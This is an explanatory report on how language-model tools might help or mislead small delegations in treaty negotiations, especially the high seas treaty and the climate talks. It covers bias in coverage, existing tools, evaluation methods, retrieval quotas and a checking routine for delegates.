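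Models can also misjudge their own bargaining strength. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), researchers gave some agents a strong fallback option and little time pressure, and gave others a weak fallback and high time pressure. The models' opening offers were largely the same in both positions, and they conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. A model could therefore advise a bloc to compromise too early, even when the bloc has enough votes to stop a proposal.

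### Replacing people and training

The harm could also build up slowly if chatbots replaced the help that developing countries now receive. Capacity-building under environmental treaties relies largely on lawyers and scientists from richer states, who train officials, run joint research programmes and share equipment. Ziegler and colleagues fear that rich governments could cut this help, falsely arguing that AI is enough to replace it. Officials in developing countries might also prefer a chatbot's quick answer to asking a neighbouring developed state.

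A chatbot can explain the rules for collecting samples on the high seas, but it can't give a biologist from Kiribati a place on a research ship or the personal contacts that come from years of working with other delegations. Developing countries negotiated for capacity-building as one of the treaty's four parts, and a donor would weaken that part by counting a chatbot subscription towards it.

This argument is about what could happen, and Ziegler and colleagues give no example of a donor that has done it. To test it, researchers would need to track spending on training before and after governments adopted AI tools and rule out other reasons for cuts, such as wider aid cuts. Ziegler and colleagues also compare LLMs with word processors and the internet, which changed diplomats' work without overturning the balance of power. Neither technology removed the need to train officials, which is some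 reason to doubt that chatbots will.

Officials could also lose skills, or never acquire them. In the invented case, a delegate who had read only a chatbot's summary of the earlier proposals, instead of working through them, might have no answer when the chair asked why the bloc wanted a yearly fee.

The evidence on lost skills is still indirect. Bhat and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with an LLM showed weaker brain connectivity and less mental engagement than those who wrote without one. The study measured effort during a task and did not test whether officials lose skills after years of using an LLM. Some of the effort saved, such as writing the ceremonial paragraphs that open a UN statement, is also of little value.

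### Who could still catch the mistake

Experienced delegates are the most obvious protection against a skewed answer, because they know which objections to expect. Ziegler and colleagues note that people rely on AI more when a task is unfamiliar, and cite a study in which clinicians who knew little about AI were seven times more likely to follow its recommendations. The delegations with the fewest experienced people would therefore have the least protection.

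Knowing the subject may not be enough to guard against a skewed answer either. Röttger and colleagues got similar results when they excluded writers who said they knew little about the issue. But the writers in the study had no official position to compare the text with, and no superior who would read it. A ministry that checks each draft against its bloc's last statement would have caught the omission in the invented case.

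Negotiating blocs add another check, since members can share experts and read each other's drafts. How much this helps depends on whether the members make the same mistake. Suppose that a chatbot omits an important objection in 40% of answers, the official misses the gap in 70% of those cases, and the statement then leaves the objection out 90% of the time. Suppose also that the bloc fails to correct 20% of these statements, and that half of those failures affect the final text. The chance that one question leads to a worse text is:

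0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5%

If the bloc's other members relied on the same chatbot, they might fail to correct 60% of the statements instead of 20%, and the chance would rise to about 7.6%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why it is safer for at least one member to work from the original documents. The risk also falls if another group with similar interests, such as the African Group, raises the objection.

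A state can also object late. When parties decide by consensus, one delegation can hold up a text until the others deal with its concern. This is a safeguard for small states, but only if their delegates learn of the problem in time, and they may be reluctant to reopen a compromise that others have spent weeks on.

The safeguard is weaker for payments from genetic resources, because the parties can adopt those rules by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. If all 108 parties voted, 28 votes against would block a proposal. The Pacific state in the invented case would therefore need 27 other parties to vote with it, and would have to explain why, in its own statement, it had welcomed the sales share.

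## What small delegations gain from AI tools

The official in the hypothetical Pacific case might have done no better without a chatbot, because they may not have had time to look for the bloc's old statement. Without AI tools, many small delegations would realistically have to leave most of the documents unread.

The UN climate talks, where developers have tried out most of the tools for negotiators, show how much there is to read. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* puts the load at more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages. At two minutes a page, that comes to:

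100,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 3,333 hours ≈ 417 eight-hour days

Two delegates sharing the pages would need about 208 working days each to read them, while a team of 40 would need ten or eleven. The larger team would still have an advantage in practice, although nobody reads everything and many of the pages repeat each other. The reading load is also growing. According to UN Today, official documents increased by 27% between the climate conferences of 2015 and 2024, and agenda items by 21%.

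Even a biased tool can help an official who lacks the time to read every submission. Suppose that 100 submissions address a question, half from developed and half from developing countries, and that each makes one important point. An official with time to read ten of them, five from each side, learns ten points. A tool that correctly reports 45 points from developed countries and 35 from developing ones is biased, but the official learns 35 points from developing countries instead of five.

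The benefit would be smaller if the official already knew which ten submissions mattered most, or if the tool mixed invented points with the real ones. Some officials can also phone an experienced colleague elsewhere in the bloc, so the tool helps them only if it is more useful than that call.

### Tasks that suit the tools

AI's productivity gains are clearest for well-defined tasks, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The report's examples are writing, coding and consulting, but treaty work also includes many well-defined tasks.

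Finding a clause is probably the safest use of an AI tool. A delegate who asks how much notice a state must give before a research cruise can open the article and check the answer in a minute. An answer that the treaty has no rule on a subject is harder to check, because there is no single article to check it against.

The best way to compare drafts is to mark every changed word with ordinary document software, then use a language model to explain which changes matter, such as a "shall" that has become "may". The treaty bot had no such list of changes, so it had to infer from isolated passages which version it was reading.

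Many delegates also have to write formal English as a second or third language. Hamzah and Cerilla's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs* describes Polly, an assistant that the environmental group GainForest developed with the Youth Negotiators Academy. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, Hamzah held daily office hours to show young negotiators from 14 countries, most of whom did not speak English as a first language, how to use Polly to analyse texts and draft statements. A delegate who knows what their government wants but writes English slowly can save hours this way and still decide what the statement contains. However, AI drafts tend to sound calmer than their writers intended.

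Machine translation is less reliable for languages with little online text. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* repeats an example from the panel's report, in which a translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

A tool could also preserve knowledge when officials change jobs. A ministry could put its past statements, instructions and meeting notes into a searchable collection, so a newcomer could ask why the country had opposed a proposal two years earlier. This would have helped the Pacific official if the departing colleague had written down the reasons.

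Such notes are often confidential, and a ministry may not want to send them to a foreign company. The United Nations panel points out that models with downloadable weights allow sensitive data to stay in the country, and that their makers can't withdraw access. This requires computers and technical staff, so small states might find it easier to run one as a bloc.

### Tools for the climate talks

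NegotiateCOP is the most developed attempt to help with countries' positions. Three German ministries and the development agency GIZ launched it at COP30, the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil. It grew out of NegotiateAI, an earlier tool for the talks on a plastics treaty. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* explains that countries from the Global South often send only two people, who must read what dozens read for other delegations.

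NegotiateCOP uses language models to analyse thousands of documents countries have submitted to the UN climate convention. *Small delegations, big impact*, from the German development ministry (BMZ), describes three functions. The Submission Explorer lets users browse by topic and picks out countries' main demands and "red lines", the points on which they say they won't give way. The position comparison shows where countries agree and differ. A chatbot searches the submissions by meaning and answers questions from them, much as the treaty bot did.

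The site is free and requires no registration. BMZ says that it stores no personal information, questions or interactions. This matters because Germany is a party to the talks, and a delegate's questions could reveal where a government expects to make concessions. Nothing suggests that Germany has misused the tool, and negotiators from the Global South helped develop it, but users have to trust another government's promise. BMZ also doesn't name the language models that process the questions.

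Brazil's foreign ministry and the UN Development Programme offered a different tool for COP30, a chatbot called Macaozinho that works in more than 50 languages and draws on official documents from bodies such as the UN's climate science panel. According to COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change*, delegations can use it to follow texts, find precedents and translate or summarise documents, while the public can ask what an acronym means. The announcement attributes the chatbot's reliability to its official sources. These reduce the risk of false climate news, but they can still leave out a country's objections.

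African negotiators also have an AI assistant from AGNES, the expert group that supports them. It helps them read draft decisions, find risks and leverage for Africa, and prepare short statements. AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI* describes the tool as "Africa-first". The assistant lists its sources when the group's library supports a point, and otherwise gives general background without a citation. An openly partisan assistant is a sensible response to the fear that general chatbots favour other countries. But the African Group has more than 50 members, and advice that suits an oil exporter may not suit an island.

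### Tools for the ocean

ChatBBNJ, the second question-answering system for the high seas treaty, is meant for people who missed the negotiations and for governments that have to write the treaty into national law. Wang and colleagues at the Ocean University of China built it by training ChatGLM, a small Chinese model with 6.2 billion parameters, on thousands of questions and answers about the law of the sea. To answer a question, the system also searches the Agreement and its draft for relevant text.

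The extra material clearly helped. Without it, ChatGLM described an "area-based management tool", the treaty's term for measures such as protected areas, as a software application. But because ChatBBNJ searches a draft as well as the final text, it could mix up versions as the other bot did. Its sources are treaty texts and don't include countries' proposals, so it has no material for explaining what Fiji asked for or why.

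Wang and colleagues report that ChatBBNJ scored 0.062 higher than ChatGLM on a measure that combines precision and recall, but the test is weaker than this result suggests. No delegates took part. One language model wrote the questions and answers, and a version of ChatGLM corrected the answers. ChatBBNJ is itself built on ChatGLM, so its resemblance to the model that corrected the answers raised its score. The scoring program compares meaning, so an answer that put 10 members on a committee instead of 15 might score almost as high as the correct one.

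IPOS, a group that prepares ocean policy options for governments, built the other ocean tool to help its own staff write briefs. The tool searches preselected sources and passes the results to commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. IPOS showed it at two ocean conferences in 2025 and chose the Seychelles as the trial case. The tool is meant to fit advice to a country's laws and policies and to include Indigenous and local knowledge, which could help a small state whose circumstances a general chatbot would miss. An IPOS expert reads each answer first, which adds a check but means delegates can't get replies outside working hours.

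| Tool | Who built it | Funding or hosting | How it treats countries' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegotiateCOP | Three German ministries and GIZ, with the consultancy PD and the negotiation centre CEMUNE | German government project, on an IONOS server in Germany | Compares written submissions by country |
| Macaozinho | UNDP and Brazil's foreign ministry | Part of their joint programme for COP30 | Answers from official UN climate documents |
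| ClimateAction-AI | AGNES | AGNES website | Looks for African interests in draft texts |
| ChatBBNJ | Ocean University of China | Grant from China's National Social Science Fund | Covers treaty texts only |
| IPOS tool | IPOS, Vital Ocean and RediMinds | IPOS names partners but no funder | Fits advice to one country's policies |

### Comparing positions by name

Comparing positions by country addresses one cause of bias directly, which is that an ordinary search can fill most of the prompt with passages from the countries that wrote the most. If a comparison tool took up to three passages from each party, a country with only one relevant passage would still be included. BMZ doesn't explain how NegotiateCOP selects its passages, but any comparison that reserves space for each country should have a similar effect.

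With a table of all the parties, the user also no longer has to know which country to ask about. If Samoa's cell is empty, the user can at least see the gap.

An empty cell can still mislead, because a country that made no submission may have spoken in the room, objected in a private meeting or relied on its bloc. A tool would have to show a bloc's position beside each of its members and mark when a member disagrees.

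"Red lines" need particular care. A government seldom publishes the least it would accept, because the other side would then offer exactly that. A tool finds public demands in a submission, and these may be firm or may be there to trade away. An experienced delegate can often tell which from years of dealing with the people who wrote the submission.

The choice of documents also affects the result. IISD's *UNFCCC Submissions Tracker* notes that academics, companies and civil society groups, as well as governments, can send views to the climate talks. If most of these non-government contributors come from rich countries, a tool that mixed their papers with governments' submissions could again give rich countries' views too much weight, a problem that comparing only governments' submissions avoids.

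The method should transfer easily to the high seas treaty. The UN already lists written input by country and bloc, and GIZ says the principle behind its tool can apply to almost any conference.

### What users and trials report

Nobody appears to have published user numbers or an independent evaluation for any of these tools. The available evidence is mostly praise at launch events. *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks* (Delgado, 2025) quotes Johannes Jacob, the data scientist designing NegotiateCOP, who said it is "leveling the playing field in the negotiations". Jacob named El Salvador, South Africa and Ivory Coast among the countries it could help. The talks were already under way at that point, and the tool was still a prototype.

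Richard Muyungi of Tanzania, who chaired the African Group of Negotiators, tried Macaozinho in Swahili during talks in Bonn in June 2025 and was "impressed with this bot". Swahili is not an official UN language, so being able to use it is a real advantage over reading the documents themselves. However, the organisers chose which comments to print, and a good first impression doesn't show whether the bot's answers were complete.

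The only figures come from a trial in Bonn in July 2025 with climate negotiators from nine African countries. They used AI to prepare questions, find perspectives they had overlooked and combine their priorities. In feedback afterwards, 91% said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and reported coordination time fell by 60%. The founders of ComplexChaos, the startup that supplied the AI, wrote the World Economic Forum article reporting these results. They don't say how many people answered. The trial had no comparison group, and structured discussion without AI might also have produced new insights.

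Still, the trial tested how quickly members of a bloc can agree on priorities. This matters to small states because agreeing in less than half the time would let them spend the rest on allies outside the bloc.

At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the UN climate secretariat released an improved version of its AI assistant, AskUNFCCC. DHA's *COP31'de yapay zeka destekli asistan göreve başladı*, from a Turkish news agency, reports that the assistant answers questions about documents, meeting schedules and the negotiations through a chat window on the secretariat's website. A delegate alone in an unfamiliar conference centre might find the schedules most useful. IANS's *COP31* (2026) reports that, at the same conference, Brazil, the UN and UNESCO called on AI companies to assess how their systems affect the reliability of climate information and to publish the findings.

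### Whether richer states gain more

Large delegations can use the same tools, and a rich ministry can also connect a model to decades of confidential files, hire engineers to maintain it and have a lawyer check each answer. This advantage is the main reason to doubt that AI will make negotiations more equal, and the UN panel's general finding supports that doubt: "Access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit."

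The United Nations panel explains that an organisation benefits from access to an AI tool only if it can fit the tool into its work, which requires skills, good data and changes in routine. One of its examples is an AI system in India that has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved people's sight because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment.

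To benefit from an AI tool in a treaty negotiation, a delegation needs someone who can check its answers and then use them. A two-person delegation can use a tool to follow what three parallel groups are discussing, but it still can't speak in all three at once.

On the other side is a simple argument about limits. A team of 40 already knows most of what is in the documents, so it has less left to learn from a summary. Suppose that a small delegation can prepare properly for 10 of 120 agenda items and a large one for 110. If AI triples the small delegation's number to 30, and the large one reaches all 120, the gap narrows:

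before: 110 − 10 = 100 items

after: 120 − 30 = 90 items

The ratio between them falls much further, from 11:1 to 4:1. But some kinds of work, such as writing amendments, have no such limit. If the small delegation used to write 10 amendments and the large one 110, and AI lets both write twice as many, the difference grows from 100 to 200. The small delegation also has more to read. AI probably helps small delegations catch up more in understanding the talks than in shaping them.

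The panel also thinks that AI may reduce differences in skill between people doing the same task while widening differences between countries. With AI, an official from Samoa might write a statement almost as good as a German official's, yet Germany could still gain more from AI overall. The panel did not study treaty talks, and it acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Its finding is a good reason to distrust claims that a free chatbot is all a small delegation needs, but it doesn't show that small delegations would be better off without one.

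Dependence is another risk. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. If Germany stopped paying for NegotiateCOP, delegations that relied on it to prepare would need a replacement at short notice. GIZ released the earlier NegotiateAI as open-source software, which makes it easier for a bloc or a UN body to take over the code.

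Offering training alongside the tools could address several of these problems. Polly's developers gave lessons before the Baku conference and helped in person during it. The UN climate secretariat has also started a training programme for negotiators, especially those from developing countries. Nearly 400 people joined its online launch, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. If donors paid for a chatbot by cutting programmes like this one, small delegations could lose more than they gained.

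### What would show a narrower gap

Counting users would show little about whether AI tools help small delegations catch up with large ones, since a popular tool might help both equally. Researchers would need to follow both small and large delegations. They could run a fair trial by randomly choosing which of the small delegations that want a tool get it first, with training, and which get it a year later. Specialists who didn't know which delegations had used AI could then grade the briefs on accuracy and on whether they missed any objections.

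Suppose the average score for small delegations' briefs rises from 40 to 55 out of 100. If the average for large delegations rises from 70 to 80 over the same period, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 25. If the large delegations' average rises to 90 instead, the gap grows to 35, even though the small delegations have gained just as much.

Better briefs might not change how small delegations negotiate, so researchers could also count how many disputed articles each one proposes wording for, how often it speaks other than to read out a general statement, and how much of its wording other states adopt. The first two measures would be more reliable, because adopted wording is hard to credit to one country when countries negotiate as a bloc.

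The trial should include a third group that gets the same money to spend on something else, such as another adviser or more travel. A two-person delegation facing three parallel meetings might gain more from a third person than from any software.

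## How to measure and reduce the skew

A trial that grades briefs can show whether a tool helps small delegations, but not whether its answers cover one side's positions better than the other's. Researchers would have to check that by comparing the answers with a list of what each side has argued. Nobody appears to have done this for a treaty. The method is fairly simple, though it needs several days' work from people who know the negotiations.

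### A test for treaty work

Experts from several blocs, such as the African Group, the Pacific islands and the European Union, would first list the positions their side has put in writing on each disputed issue. Each entry needs a dated document so the other experts can check it. Entries from both sides also need a similar level of detail, because a model can much more easily mention "supports a payment linked to sales" than "wants a yearly fee that starts before any product reaches the market". If one side's list had mostly easy entries, the lists themselves would create a gap in how often the model mentions each side's positions.

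The researchers would then ask each model the same questions in several forms. One wording might ask for the main positions on payments, and a matched pair might ask for developed countries' objections and developing countries' objections. Asking about ten issues in three wordings and three languages, five times each, would produce 450 answers per model. The researchers could also run the test with and without all the listed documents in the prompt. If the gap disappeared with the documents, missing information would be the likely cause.

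Raters would read the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. For each listed position, they would mark whether the answer reports it correctly, gets it wrong or leaves it out. They would need a rule against counting one vague sentence, such as "developing countries want fairness", as several positions. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) solved this problem by letting each sentence match only one viewpoint when a program compared models' answers with lists of human viewpoints.

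Software could do the scoring more cheaply, but common measures of similarity are bad at detecting who said what. Cunningham and colleagues tested one such measure on an invented debate about buying doughnuts for an office. A summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately put the two in the right order, but only narrowly, with 0.50 for the swapped summary and 0.56 for the paraphrase. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judge. That recommendation would apply to a little-known Pacific proposal.

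### The coverage gap

The main result would be the coverage gap: the share of developed countries' listed positions that the answers mention, minus the share of developing countries' positions. Suppose a model correctly mentions 18 of 20 positions from developed countries and 11 of 20 from developing ones:

18/20 − 11/20 = 90% − 55% = 35 percentage points

A positive number means that developed countries get fuller coverage, and a negative one means the opposite. With only 20 positions on each side, the result is uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% range gives:

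0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.35 ± 0.25

The true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 60 points. With 100 positions on each side and the same percentages, the margin of error would shrink to about 11 points either way. Repeated attempts average out the model's randomness, but only a longer list of positions reduces the risk that the experts happened to pick unusual ones.

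The gap alone can also be misleading. A model that mentions only four of 20 positions from each side has a gap of zero but serves both sides poorly. The 11 positions in the example might include nine of ten from the Group of 77 and China but only two of ten from the Pacific islands, so researchers should also publish the results for each bloc.

A model could also improve its coverage by guessing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a system can look more pluralistic simply by producing more views, including ones that nobody holds. Raters should therefore count invented positions separately.

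An answer can also mention a position without explaining it. To measure how well an answer explains a position, raters could adapt the five-point scale in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), where 1 means that a summary contains none of an article's main arguments and 3 means that it contains about half. An answer that says the Pacific islands want a yearly fee, without saying why, would count as covering their position but score low on this scale.

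Finally, checking a model against a list of official positions can't show whether it omits ideas that no government has submitted. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes four models' answers to questions about development in Africa. None of the answers mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or any other thinker from the African tradition that challenges mainstream ideas of development. A model could report every African Group submission correctly and still omit this tradition.

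### Fuller and translated documents

The most obvious remedy is to give the model sources it lacks, such as statements that exist only in Spanish or French, transcripts of meetings, and research by authors from the countries concerned. The best evidence for this comes from outside diplomacy. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) compares answers based on an ordinary document collection with answers based on one enriched with opinions. Human annotators preferred the answers from the enriched collection in 38 of 48 pairs (79.2%).

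The sample is small, and the annotators judged how well the answers conveyed a range of opinion, not whether a treaty lawyer could rely on them. Adding documents helps only if the search finds them. If a developer adds 50 Pacific statements and 500 European research papers, the islands' share of the passages may shrink. Translations can also lose meaning, so a tool should keep the original text beside the English version for speakers of the original language to check.

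### A quota for each bloc

A retrieval quota reserves some of the places in the prompt for passages from each side. In the earlier example, where developed states wrote three-quarters of the relevant passages and got about 15 of the 20 places, a quota could give each side ten.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a quota for the documents a model receives, using 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. They tilted a document collection by adding articles that were factually correct but argued for only one side. Normally, the model received the five documents that best matched the question. With the quota, it received two documents in favour, two against and one neutral. Another model labelled each answer +1 (in favour), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). The table shows the average labels when the added articles made up about 19% of the debate documents on each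 topic.

| Method | Collection tilted in favour | Collection tilted against |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Prompt asking for balance | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and prompt | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota reduced the lean much more than the prompt did, and combining them left almost no lean on average. Answers that are one-sided in opposite directions can also average out to near zero, but a separate test suggests that individual answers improved too. Without any added articles, the combined method raised ratings for coverage of the arguments from 3.995 to 4.505 out of 5, while accuracy ratings hardly changed (4.790 and 4.757). A model gave these ratings, and two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the combined method.

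Choosing documents only because they differ from one another is not a good substitute for the quota, since two documents can use different arguments and still take the same side. When Yang and colleagues tried this on the collection tilted toward the "against" side, the model received slightly fewer of the added articles than under the quota (0.90 per question instead of 0.99), but its answers leaned more (−0.148 instead of +0.038).

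A quota can't fill places for which no documents exist. The program searched the 50 best matches for each question, and if one side was still short, it filled the remaining places with whatever ranked highest. It also had to classify each document's stance, and it sometimes confused support with opposition. This would be easier for a treaty tool because most submissions carry the name of a country or bloc. All the tests were in English, and a language model wrote the added articles.

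### When equal space misleads

Giving both sides equal space can make a lopsided dispute look even. Suppose 100 of a treaty's 108 parties accept a proposal and eight island states object. If each side gets 10 of 20 passages, a reader may think the parties are evenly split.

One alternative is to match the real spread of opinion. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) does this with customer reviews. In one example, 60% of a hotel's guests are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. An ordinary search tends to return mostly satisfied reviews, so the summary may never mention the noise. The method picks reviews whose mix of opinions is as close as possible to the mix in the whole collection. It reduced the mismatch by at least 43% in each of three collections.

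For the island states, however, a proportional share would be very small:

20 × 8 / 108 ≈ 1.5 passages

That may not be enough to explain why they object. Thakur and colleagues found a similar tension. Their method beat one designed for variety by eight percentage points when a panel of models judged whether answers reflected how common each view was. The two methods were about equal when the panel judged only whether answers mentioned every view.

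Somebody also has to decide what the shares should represent. Thakur and colleagues usually took them from the documents. In a treaty negotiation, that would reproduce any imbalance in who writes the most. Shares based on the number of countries would favour developing countries, while shares based on population would favour India and China over small island states. The best compromise for a delegate is probably to give each bloc enough space for its reasons and to state how many countries support each position.

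Blocs also overlap, and their members don't always agree. Fiji can speak through the Pacific islands group, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Group of 77 and China, so a quota for each bloc could count the same view three times. A member that disagrees with all three might get no space. A tool should therefore also search for each country's own statements.

### Names and gaps in the answer

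Answers are easier to check when they name who holds each view. If an answer says "the Pacific islands asked for a fee in their statement of 20 August" rather than "some countries prefer a fee", an official can look up the statement. Ziegler and colleagues thought their bot's answers on benefit-sharing would have been stronger with direct references to developing countries' own statements.

The staged summaries of parliamentary debates described earlier show one way to build this in. Cunningham and colleagues had the model record two or three quotations from each speech along with the speaker's position. With Claude Sonnet 4, the full method raised the predicted score for a speaker in the middle of a debate from 0.17 to 0.26 (calculated from the paper's figures). The score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so some of the gain came from lowering the scores of speakers the ordinary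 summary had favoured.

A tool should also report when it finds nothing, in words such as "no statement from the African Group in this collection". It should not write "the African Group has no objection", which is a claim about the group's views. A reported gap can still be wrong. The treaty bot answered that the size of a committee was not specified when the number was in its prompt.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

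The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, using 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two rival national accounts. For example, the American account of the Greek Civil War said that the United States helped defend Greek democracy, while the Soviet account said that Western powers interfered in a popular movement for independence. The models had to choose one account, call both equally correct or call both wrong.

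The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes." In another version, they left out that sentence but named the country behind each account. The table shows how often four models chose the American and the Chinese account of 14 events involving both countries. The remaining answers treated the two accounts alike.

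| Model | Original prompt (US / China) | Told to be unbiased | Countries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 81% / 19% | 83% / 17% | 71% / 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% / 24% | 24% / 21% | 38% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% / 21% | 36% / 17% | 24% / 14% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% / 14% | 67% / 14% | 14% / 24% |

The models answered each question three times, so each percentage is based on 42 answers, and one answer equals 2.4 percentage points. The instruction changed how often GPT-4o mini chose the American account by one answer, in the wrong direction. For each of the other models, that count changed by at most two answers.

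Naming the countries had a larger but less predictable effect. GigaChat called the accounts equally correct in 62% of its answers, up from 14%, while Llama chose the American account more often. If a tool names who holds each view, the names may change how the model judges the arguments, so developers should test the tool with and without the names.

Salnikov and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that the American account appeared as China's and the Chinese account as America's. The share of answers calling both accounts wrong rose from zero to 43% for GPT-4o mini and from 5% to 76% for Llama. The researchers suggest the models were confused. Rejecting both may also have been sensible, because an account that criticises America is hard to believe as America's own. The swap therefore can't cleanly separate a preference for a country's name from a preference for its arguments.

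A one-sided instruction worked far better than the neutral one. All four models chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time when told to answer as a Chinese patriot. So a delegate can get a model to argue for one side much more easily than to stop favouring either side.

The researchers report that translating the prompts into Chinese, Russian or French made only a marginal difference, but their tables show a somewhat larger one. GPT-4o mini chose the American account for 79% of the events in English and 57% in Chinese, although with only 14 events in total, this is a difference of three events.

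The study has other limits. It covers four major powers, and China is the only one from the Global South. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers reviewed and edited. Choosing one account more often also doesn't prove bias, because that account may fit the evidence better.

Later studies of newer models and other tasks support the main finding. Bladon and Bent weakened Qwen's preference for China by telling it to answer neutrally, but did not remove it. The instruction had even less effect when they asked who had acted less justifiably, leaving odds of about 7 to 1. Telling GPT-5 to give all speakers equal attention made its parliamentary summaries worse. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the score for a speaker in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

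Vague requests for fairness seem to do little by themselves to reduce the skew. Asking for a specific output, such as one paragraph per negotiating bloc with a source for each claim, may work better because the user can check whether the model complied.

### Further training

Developers can also reward a model during training for covering more viewpoints. Fu and colleagues trained small models this way on questions about everyday moral situations. An answer earned a higher reward if it matched more of the viewpoints on a reference list and did not repeat itself. Before this training, a model with three billion parameters scored 16.6 on a test of coverage with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when told to give several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without that instruction.

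That is a large improvement, bigger than the one from prompting. But this training needs reference lists, and a language model wrote most of the viewpoints in this study before people reviewed them. For a treaty, the experts' lists of positions could be the reference lists. Developers would have to keep some issues out of training and test the model on those, or it might only learn to repeat the lists.

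Covering more perspectives also doesn't guarantee that a model covers the right people. For example, a model could learn to offer five perspectives on every question but make up the Pacific perspective. Ziegler and colleagues warn that methods for removing bias sometimes work only superficially, so developers should measure the coverage gap again after each round of training.

### Models run by countries or blocs

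Ziegler and colleagues argue that developing countries need the technical capacity to build and control their own tools instead of relying on technology companies and donors. A bloc that runs its own system can choose the documents, set the quotas, read the hidden instructions and keep the same version throughout a negotiation.

Controlling a model doesn't remove the preferences it acquired in training. A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict how it votes on UN resolutions. In the historical test, GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one for 64% of the events. A Pacific bloc that downloaded a model, or even trained one, would still have to test it for bias.

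A bloc could run its own search and quotas on modest equipment and send only public passages to a commercial model. The program that Yang and colleagues used to sort documents took about a tenth of a second for 20 documents on one graphics card, and about a second on an ordinary processor. The language model took about six seconds to write an answer. The bloc would still have to pay someone to maintain the system, which may be harder for small states than buying the computer.

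Local control is most valuable for objections that never reached the public record. A delegate who heard one in a closed meeting could add a note that only the bloc's members can read, marked with the date, the source and the words "not public". The tool should keep these notes separate from official statements. This works only if delegates are willing to disclose what they heard, and some will refuse because the note could reveal what their government would accept or because another delegation spoke in confidence.

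### A routine for delegates

A delegate can't retrain a model the day before a meeting, but can make its omissions easier to spot. Nobody has tested the following routine as a whole.

1. Before opening the chatbot, write down your country's position and find your bloc's latest statement.
2. Give the model the adopted treaty, any draft decision now under discussion and the latest public statement from each bloc. Leave out superseded drafts, and keep confidential instructions out of public tools.
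3. Ask what each bloc has said about the issue. Request the document and an exact quotation for every position, and the words "nothing found" where there is none.
4. Ask for your own bloc's objections and then, in the same words, for the European Union's. Compare the detail and the reasons given.
5. Start a new conversation and ask again in different words, or in another language you read well. Look for positions that appear in only one answer.
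6. Open the documents and check every quotation you plan to use, along with any "nothing found" that surprises you.
7. Ask a colleague in the bloc what is missing, especially from meetings that left no record.

If there is time for only one check, it should be to compare the draft statement with the bloc's last one, line by line.
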